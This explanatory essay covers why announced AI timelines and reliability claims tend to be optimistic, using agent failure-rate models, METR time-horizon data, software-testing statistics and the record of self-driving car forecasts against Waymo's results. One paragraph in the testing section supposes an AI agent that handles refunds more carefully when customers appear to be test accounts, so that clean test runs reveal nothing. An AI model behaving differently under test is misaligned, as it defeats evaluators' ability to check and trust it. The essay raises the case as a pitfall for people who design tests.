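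Successful remedies are only limited evidence of why the estimates were too low. Eliasson cites studies in which overruns fell after Norway introduced outside checks on early estimates and after Britain began adding uplifts based on past projects. But an outside reviewer can catch both wishful thinking and lies, and more precise estimates would also reduce the effect of selection. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends making the institutions that propose projects share the financial risk. If overruns then fell, that would suggest deception had been a cause, although honest optimists might also take more care with their own money at stake.

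There is good evidence that optimism and deception both occur, and selection must have some effect wherever uncertain estimates influence approval. The available data cannot show how much each of the three contributes. Eliasson thinks the breakdown hardly matters to a government, which should be ready to cancel projects anyway as their true costs emerge. It matters more to someone who has only a published date and must decide how far to trust it.

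### Dates from AI companies

All of these causes could affect the dates that AI companies announce. Researchers at these companies are forecasting their own work, and a successful demonstration makes it easy to imagine the remaining steps going smoothly. People who expect powerful AI soon are also probably more likely to found or join an AI company. Eliasson suspects something similar of project managers. The staff's forecasts could then be too early even if they were all sincere.

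The companies also have reasons to skew their dates. They raise money and recruit on the promise of early results, and an investor will pay more for a product that seems two years away than for one that seems ten years away. But a company that fears regulation may prefer to make powerful AI sound distant. A company that believes its date should give the same one to investors and regulators and plan its own spending around it, though outsiders seldom see enough of those plans to check.

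Selection also biases the estimates when journalists quote the boldest forecast. Suppose ten forecasters have no bias, and their independent errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The earliest date will on average be about three years too early. With a hundred forecasters, it will be about five years too early. As with the jars of coins, the date in the headline could be too early even if the forecasters' average date is too late.

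The product's scope may also grow. A company that promised an assistant to draft emails may decide that customers want it to send them too, and an assistant that sends emails has to be far more dependable. If the work then falls behind, Brooks's law suggests that hiring more engineers may not put it back on schedule.

How much to correct a forecast therefore depends on where it came from. Overruns on railways and dams partly reflect competition for approval and, in some cases, deception. A correction based on those overruns would probably be too large for an anonymous survey that reports every researcher's answer, but it could be too small for the earliest date in a hundred press releases.

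## Why does each further gain in reliability take so long?

Even unbiased forecasters can predict dependable systems too early, because reliability becomes harder to improve as it rises. A system has many chances to fail during a long task. Once developers have fixed the common causes of failure, the remaining ones are rare, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

### Chains of steps

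Suppose an AI agent books business trips, and each trip takes 20 steps, such as reading the calendar, comparing flights and paying for the hotel. If each step works 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, the agent books the whole trip correctly 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time. For 99% of trips to be right, each step has to work 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 99.95% of the time, so the developers have to cut the failure rate of every step twentyfold, from 1% to 0.05%.

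The same agent would complete 95% of five-step trips but only 37% of 100-step trips. A customer who has seen it book a few simple trips will probably overestimate how well it would handle a conference for 50 people.

The 82% depends on the steps failing independently. If the agent misreads the destination on one trip in 100 and then gets every step of that trip wrong, each step still fails 1% of the time, but 99% of trips succeed. Most real systems probably fall between these two cases.

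### A constant failure rate

Few tasks divide neatly into 20 equal steps. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. He measured the minutes by how long a human would take. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

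where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, and in general doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Solving for t gives the longest task that an agent can do at a required success rate p:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task if the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
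|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 52 seconds |

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks of under nine minutes.

Ord used the model to estimate how long higher reliability takes to arrive, using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine takes about two more years. Newer METR data, analysed in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, give a shorter doubling time of about 4.3 months, which would reduce the four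 years to a little over two.

The model fits METR's results only roughly. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long.

### When agents can correct their mistakes

The constant-rate model ignores recovery, though many mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose the booking agent still gets 1% of steps wrong but notices 90% of these mistakes and redoes the step. Only about 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the success rate on 20-step trips rises from 82% to 98%, a gain of almost a full nine of reliability.

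The gain depends on the agent noticing a mistake while it can still undo it. It can cancel a hotel booking, for example, but it can't recall a confidential email. A mistake it misses can also lead to others, since an agent with the wrong travel date will book the wrong flight, hotel and taxi.

Humans seem to recover from errors better than a constant failure rate would allow. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier errors, but noted that combining the results of stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

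In February 2026 he withdrew the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis, in which every agent's failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. It used a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ (lambda) sets the timescale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

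For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate makes short tasks less reliable, because more of the failures come early. With a k of 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, or about ten minutes. The data do not show which curve is right, because the two differ most at high success rates, where there are few failures to measure.

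An agent's failure rate may not fall as it works. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling rate would. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. On average it completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight. The agent's failure rate never changes during any task, but it appears to become steadier as it works because nearly all of its eight-hour successes come from the easier half.

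Repeating the same task can help separate these explanations. With a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a two-hour task once. If the rate rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's repeated runs. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate, as they would if early mistakes caused later ones. But this conclusion rests on assumptions that the data can't test, including that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. To check this, METR would need to test agents on several lengths of the same task.

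### Rare cases

Even a short task can be hard to do reliably if its inputs vary widely, as invoices do. Developers of a system that reads invoices might first fix its handling of American dates, which cause trouble every day, then credit notes, which cause trouble every week, and eventually a handwritten invoice in two currencies, which turns up once a year.

A simple model ranks the causes of failure from commonest to rarest and assumes that the cause at rank k turns up in proportion to 1/k^s. If s is 2, the second cause is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Developers fix the causes in order, because the common ones show up first. After K fixes, the remaining failures are the sum of 1/k^s over all the ranks beyond K, which is roughly

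K^(1−s) / (s − 1)

To divide this by ten, developers need 10^(1/(s−1)) times as many fixes, which is 10 times as many if s is 2 and 100 times as many if s is 1.5.

| Reduction in failures | Fixes needed if s = 2 | Fixes needed if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 59 |
| 99% | 61 | about 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 608 | about 590,000 |

Even in the easier case, a team that eliminated 90% of its failures with six fixes in the first week would need another 55 fixes to eliminate 99% and 547 more to eliminate 99.9%. After that first week, the team might reasonably expect to finish within the month.

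Ordinary software behaves somewhat like this. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed failures during the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.7-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. Reaching the 130th failure took about 12 times as much total running time as reaching the 40th, because rarer faults take longer to appear. If testers fixed one fault after each failure, the improvement fits an s of about 2.1. This is one program, and the average times are estimates from a statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their work.

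The best-known evidence on rare faults comes from Edward Adams, who analysed the faults that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. *Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) reproduces his figures for nine products, including operating systems and databases. In the first product, 34% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Only 0.7% would each cause one about every 19 months.

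In Mills's table, the most common 2% of faults cause about two thirds of failures, and the rarest third cause less than 1%. Programmers who fixed the most common 0.7% would remove about 42% of failures. To cut the remaining failures tenfold, they would have to fix 19% of the faults, about 28 times as many. That multiple falls between the results for an s of 2 and an s of 1.5. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, confuses the number of faults with the number of failures in concluding from Adams's work that testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures.

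Adams's data are old, and Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the dataset is tiny. It is still valuable because it records how much customers used the software, which most collections of bug reports do not. Without that information, nobody can tell a rare fault from one in a feature hardly anyone uses.

Rare faults still matter in a widely used product. A fault that one customer would encounter once in 5,000 years will occur about every five years among 1,000 customers. A large customer base also helps developers find such faults, so a company may learn more from a month of supervised release than from years of laboratory testing.

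An AI system may be harder to finish than IBM's software. A program has a finite number of faults, which its programmers could in principle fix. But people keep inventing new kinds of invoice, so a system that reads invoices will always encounter new rare cases.

### When would each nine take the same work?

In the rare-case model, each nine takes many times more work than the last. Andrej Karpathy meant his "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work, as a warning about demonstrations, but it predicts much faster progress than the rare-case model does. Suppose a team reaches its first nine in a year and needs four nines. By Karpathy's rule, it will finish in four years. In the rare-case model, if s is 2 and the team keeps fixing causes of failure at the same pace, it will need about 1,000 years. Some systems do reach four nines, so either the causes of failure sometimes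 become rare faster than this, or developers have better methods than fixing them one by one.

Each nine, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, takes the same number of fixes if every cause of failure is rarer than the one before it by a constant percentage. If that percentage is 10%, for example, each nine takes about 22 fixes. Some evidence supports this pattern. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, ran programs repeatedly with random inputs and found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected errors. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, found roughly the same.

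Even if each tenfold reduction in failures requires the same number of fixes, the later fixes can take more work. When a system fails a tenth as often, its testers have to run it about ten times as long to see the same number of failures. The work for each reduction stays constant only if each hour of running the system also takes a tenth of the work, perhaps because ten times as many customers are using it or because engineers have built a good simulator.

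The rare-case model also would not apply if one improvement fixed many causes of failure at once. A larger model with more varied training might handle the two-currency invoice without having seen one. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy, saying that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving an AI system into a new job might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy agreed that these models are more general but doubted how much they can do without further work, because they still have many gaps.

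Ord's calculation of two years for each further nine of reliability assumes that the trend in time horizons continues. AI companies have sustained that trend by rapidly increasing their spending, so a constant two years per nine doesn't mean a constant amount of work. If their budgets stopped growing, each nine could take longer even if the technical problem were no harder.

### Repairs that cause new failures

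A repair can also introduce a new fault. Mills, citing Adams, puts the chance of this at 15% or more. The risk hardly matters while programmers are fixing common faults, but matters a great deal once only rare ones are left.

In the first IBM product, the average fault caused a failure about once in 1,150 months. If a repair has a 15% chance of adding a fault of average frequency, it adds one failure per 7,700 months on average. Repairing a fault that appears once in 60,000 months would then cause about eight times as many failures as it prevented. By this calculation, programmers should leave 63% of the faults alone unless they can catch their own new mistakes before release. Repairing only the other 37% leaves about 2.4% of the original failure rate, a gain of only about 1.6 nines.

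Programmers can't easily follow that advice because they seldom know how rare a fault is. Littlewood (1996) explains in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that even after a successful fix, nobody knows how much reliability has improved. He and Strigini also warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, so engineers working on safety-critical software can't assume that new faults will average out.

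Retraining an AI model may be riskier than editing a program. A programmer can often confine a change to one part of the code, but retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for many different tasks. A model retrained to read invoices in two currencies may become slightly worse at reading ordinary ones.

Mills thought that programmers should avoid the problem by making far fewer mistakes. In his method, called Cleanroom, they write an exact specification and use mathematical arguments to verify each part of the program against it. A separate team then tests the program on inputs that resemble real use. He cites a 25,000-line program that ran the data network for the 1980 American census for ten months without an observed failure. He was promoting his own method and chose his own examples, but they do show that a complex program can be dependable from the start. The method is hard to apply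 to AI because it needs an exact specification, and nobody has defined a helpful reply to a customer as exactly as engineers can define the correct total of a column of census figures.

### Conditions that change after release

A system that was reliable in testing can become less reliable without any change to its code. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can crash far more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from tests at another. In the online discussion where Jones commented on Adams's data, Ladkin gave the example of tests run before 2000, which could not show how a program would handle later dates unless the testers had included them.

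New capabilities also change how people use a program, and the new uses create pressure for further changes. *A model of large program development*, an early study of how software evolves, describes this loop. Each change tends to leave the program less orderly and harder to manage unless someone spends time tidying it up.

For AI, this loop can hide progress. People who trust a translation tool with restaurant menus may start using it for rental contracts. Contracts are harder to translate, so the tool's overall failure rate could rise even after its developers have improved it on both kinds of text.

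### What a demonstration leaves out

Demonstrations usually leave out the rare cases. Suppose a customer-service system answers common questions perfectly but fails on all the unusual ones, which make up 10% of calls. If its makers demonstrate it on 30 common questions, it will get every one right. On 30 calls picked at random, it would have a 4% chance of a perfect score. The makers may choose common questions without intending to mislead anyone, because those questions come to mind first.

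Karpathy is therefore least impressed by demonstrations prepared for him. He is somewhat more impressed when he can try the system himself, but even that doesn't show how it will handle all the situations customers will bring.

A demonstration may show only the best of several attempts. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds on at least one of k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, but on all k with probability p^k.

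| Success rate on one try | At least once in five tries | Every time in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

With five tries, even the makers of the 50% system will almost certainly have a success to film. A viewer who sees only that take can't tell the system from the 99% one.

Success in at least one of several attempts is a fair measure for a verifiable task, one whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically. If a system writes a program that passes a thorough set of tests 70% of the time, a developer who runs it five times will get at least one passing version 99.8% of the time. A computer can't check a letter to a client this way, so somebody would have to read all five drafts.

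Real attempts at the same task are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of cases where METR ran the same agent on the same task several times. All the runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes in four runs cut the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas independent runs with the same constant failure rate on every task would cut it by a factor of four. An agent that has succeeded several times on one task is therefore more likely to succeed again than the table implies, but running it again after a failure is less likely to help.

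Human review can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a reviewer catches 95% of the mistakes before they reach customers. Customers see errors in only 0.5% of answers, so a system with one nine of reliability appears to have 2.3. To remove the reviewer without customers seeing more errors, the developers would have to cut the system's own error rate twentyfold.

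## How much testing shows that a system is dependable?

Before a company removes a human reviewer, it needs evidence that the system makes few enough mistakes on its own. Collecting that evidence can take longer than making the system reliable, because a short test usually misses rare failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure.

### The rule of three

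Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

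p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. One failure raises this bound to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n.

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
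| 99.99% (four nines) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

For a task whose results can be checked automatically, 3,000 trials may take an afternoon. But if an assistant drafts 20 contracts a day and a lawyer needs half an hour to check each one, 3,000 trials take 150 working days and 1,500 hours of the lawyer's time.

A system that only just meets its target will nearly always fail the test. If its true success rate is 99%, it has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, it needs a failure rate of about 0.23%. For a 90% chance, it needs a rate of about 0.035%, which is 28 times lower than the 1% limit being tested. Developers can allow a few failures instead, but then they need more trials.

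The 95% means that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass only 5% of the time, not that 95% of the systems that pass have a lower failure rate. Suppose we test 100 systems: 90 that fail 1% of the time and ten that never fail. About four of the 90 will pass along with the ten perfect ones, so nearly a third of the systems that pass will have a 1% failure rate.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

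In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles, which would take about 20 years.

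Even these figures are optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it was safer. That would take the hundred cars about 500 years. A fleet 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles.

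The number of years that testing takes depends on the size of the fleet, as a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list objected in a discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, which is enough to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. They would cover the first 275 million miles in about five months. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product, and all other road users are taking part in the test. Waymo's taxis now accumulate driverless miles in much the same way, by carrying passengers.

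### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation rules require some aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would have to test a program to show that it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

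Extrapolating from past improvement can predict how many bugs programmers must remove to reach a target, but they would still have to find those bugs by testing. In one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as the programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would reach the aviation target once the programmers had removed 23 bugs. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

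Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and use the answer most versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every programmer. The same problem probably arises when one AI model checks another's work, since the second may well misread an invoice that the first misread.

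Testing can easily miss these joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. After a year of testing, the engineers will probably have seen no joint failures. If they then assume the versions fail independently, they will estimate that the system fails once in about 33 million hours, when it actually fails over 300 times as often.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

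t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 95% chance of running another 53. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have a 50% chance of running a billion more. A tester with strong prior beliefs can make stronger claims, but those claims then rest mostly on the beliefs.

Very reliable software can exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could be confident of their reliability only after many switches had been in use for a long time.

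Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody could demonstrate reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had not meant to set a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. For an AI system that sorts customer emails, 99.9% reliability may be plenty, and 3,000 trials are feasible.

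### When a clean run misleads

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Testers who pick 300 cases at random have a 74% chance of missing a type of case that makes up one in 1,000. If they write the cases themselves, they may never think of that type, and adding more cases of the usual kind won't help.

Repeating a test case adds much less evidence than adding a new one, because an agent's runs at the same task tend to end the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task. With 50 tasks, that would make 300 runs, but the evidence would be closer to that from 50 independent trials than from 300. If every run succeeded, a cautious tester would claim a failure rate below 6%, not below 1%.

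Changing the system also weakens the old evidence. If a team aiming for 99.9% reliability sees one failure, it can leave the fault alone and continue to 4,700 trials, or fix it and start a new run of 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the earlier trials still count after a fix only if the team is confident that the fix added no new fault. A company that replaces its AI model every three months would have to check nearly 50 tasks every working day to support a 99.9% claim for each model before replacing it.

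Faulty questions can make a good system look bad. If 1% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about three questions in 300 and will have only a 5% chance of passing all of them. A lenient marker, by contrast, conceals real failures.

Dependability is hardest to show when a system behaves differently under test. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds more carefully when customers have names like "Test User 7". Its makers could run 30,000 trials without a failure and learn nothing about how it treats real customers. Training on similar tests could produce this habit without any intent to deceive. More trials can't solve the problem, so testers have to make the test indistinguishable from real use or check a sample of the agent's work after release.

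### Why METR does not report a 99% time horizon

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. It explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design and to get reliable human times for.

METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, puts the requirement at about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, the same number that the rule of three gives for two nines. Five bands would require about 1,500 tasks. Fithian (2026) had 228 tasks of all lengths when he reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

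To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would need a set of tasks of which far fewer than 1% are faulty. If 2% were impossible to complete, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

Reading a 99% horizon off a fitted curve is a poor substitute for direct testing, since the two curves that Ord compared gave answers 20 times apart. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99% of two-minute tasks should therefore do almost as well on 30-minute ones, so a tiny change in its measured success rate could move its 99% horizon from two minutes to 30. Even 50% horizons depend on the method used. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake reduced them by up to 20% for recent models.

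METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the other two, because those two have closely resembled each other. This is a reasonable guess about its growth, but a customer can't tell from it whether to trust today's agents with a ten-minute task or only a ten-second one.

### Substitutes for testing

Simulation can run a huge number of trials cheaply and repeat rare situations on demand. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible since 1993. But testers have to trust that the simulator is realistic and that the program checking the results is correct. Simulating one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the queue for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

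Testers can also save time by counting milder failures. American drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 174 for every death, so a hundred cars that drove for a month without a crash could show that they crash no more often than humans. But software may crash in different ways, and a fleet with half as many crashes as human drivers would be no safer if each crash was twice as likely to kill someone. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 60% of ordinary crashes may go unreported, which makes crash counts hard to compare.

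In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average.

Evidence about how engineers designed a system can support claims that testing alone can't, but it has limits too. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that a driverless car could meet every American federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". A design method's good record also helps only a little. If all nine earlier products of a method met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the tenth product a 10 in 11 chance of meeting its target.

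A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. But it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say that proof is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. More generally, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare as "so often wrong".

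Proof is more useful for a small safeguard than for a whole AI system. A company might let an AI agent pay bills but add a short conventional program that blocks any payment above $500. If engineers can prove that the program works, they don't have to show that the agent almost never tries to pay $50,000 by mistake. British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach around 1991. They told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection.

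The remaining option is to release the system in stages, which Kalra and Paddock recommend in the form of pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn. Real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and evidence accumulates faster as the number of users grows, but the system can still fail. By the Bayesian formula above, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 10% chance of reaching 10,000 hours without a failure, however gradually its makers expand the release. Smaller stages let the makers stop after the first failure, while few people depend on the system. This is enough protection if the failure is a mistaken refund, but not if it is so severe that it must not happen even once.

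## How did self-driving cars compare with their forecasts?

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of AI moving from demonstration to unattended use. Car and technology companies have announced dates for driverless cars since at least 2012, and California's regulators now publish quarterly figures on driverless service. Most of the announced dates were far too early, though the size of the error depends heavily on what each company promised.

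### From the desert to the taxi service

DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. In November 2007, six finished the Urban Challenge, which added junctions and other traffic.

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Its first goals were to cover 100,000 miles and to complete ten set routes without a human taking over. The team met both goals in about a year and a half, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 talk by Dolgov, who has worked on the project since its early days.

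A public service took another decade. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. The project became Waymo in 2016 and opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers at the wheel. The general public there had to wait until October 2020 to ride with nobody in the driver's seat.

Waymo then grew quickly. In February 2023, it reported its first million miles without a driver (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. They had reached nearly 500,000 by March 2026, according to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*.

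### What the companies promised

| Forecaster and date | Promise | Due | Situation at the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "Ordinary people can experience this" within five years | September 2017 | Selected residents near Phoenix could ride, with a safety driver |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | Late 2019 | Waymo ran a small service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
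| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Its partner Argo AI had just begun rides in Miami, with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" | September 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft rides, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
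| General Motors, owner of Cruise, November 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise had postponed its launch |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo had several hundred cars |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had none |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, January 2025 | "Unsupervised" paid service in Austin | June 2025 | The service opened on time, with an employee in the passenger seat |

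Only Brin can fairly claim to have been right on time, because he promised only that people would experience a self-driving car. Someone who rode near Phoenix in 2017 had done so, even with a safety driver. Tesla met its 2025 date, but its cars were not "unsupervised" as promised. Musk's 2016 promise was for a single drive, and he missed that date too, so even demonstrations can be late.

Urmson's promise was closer to a target than a forecast, because he told a TED audience that his team was committed to it. Lyft's was the most ambitious, since it required driverless cars to outnumber human drivers across a whole country.

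Waymo now gives half a million rides a week, about a fourteenth of the million a day it described in 2018. A shortage of vehicles probably doesn't explain the gap, because the company had a deal for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and never used most of it.

Companies have done better on some newer targets. Waymo promised to add five American cities in 2026. It began the year in five and was operating in 15 by November, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Deadlines are probably easier to meet once a system works somewhere. However, eWeek projected from Waymo's growth that it would reach a million weekly rides by early 2026, about twice what the company achieved. Rides had been doubling every five months, but the next doubling took eleven.

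### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites these figures from the state's regulator.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The first figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes by Waymo's count, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026, a difference too large to be due to chance.

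The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

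Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so its figures don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The evidence on deaths is thin, because 270 million miles is slightly less than the RAND calculation would require even if nobody had died.

Waymo has struggled on freeways. It stopped freeway rides in the spring of 2026 and recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo resumed the rides at the end of July. At least eight more such incidents occurred from October onward, and Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars entered lanes closed off with cones even after a further software update.

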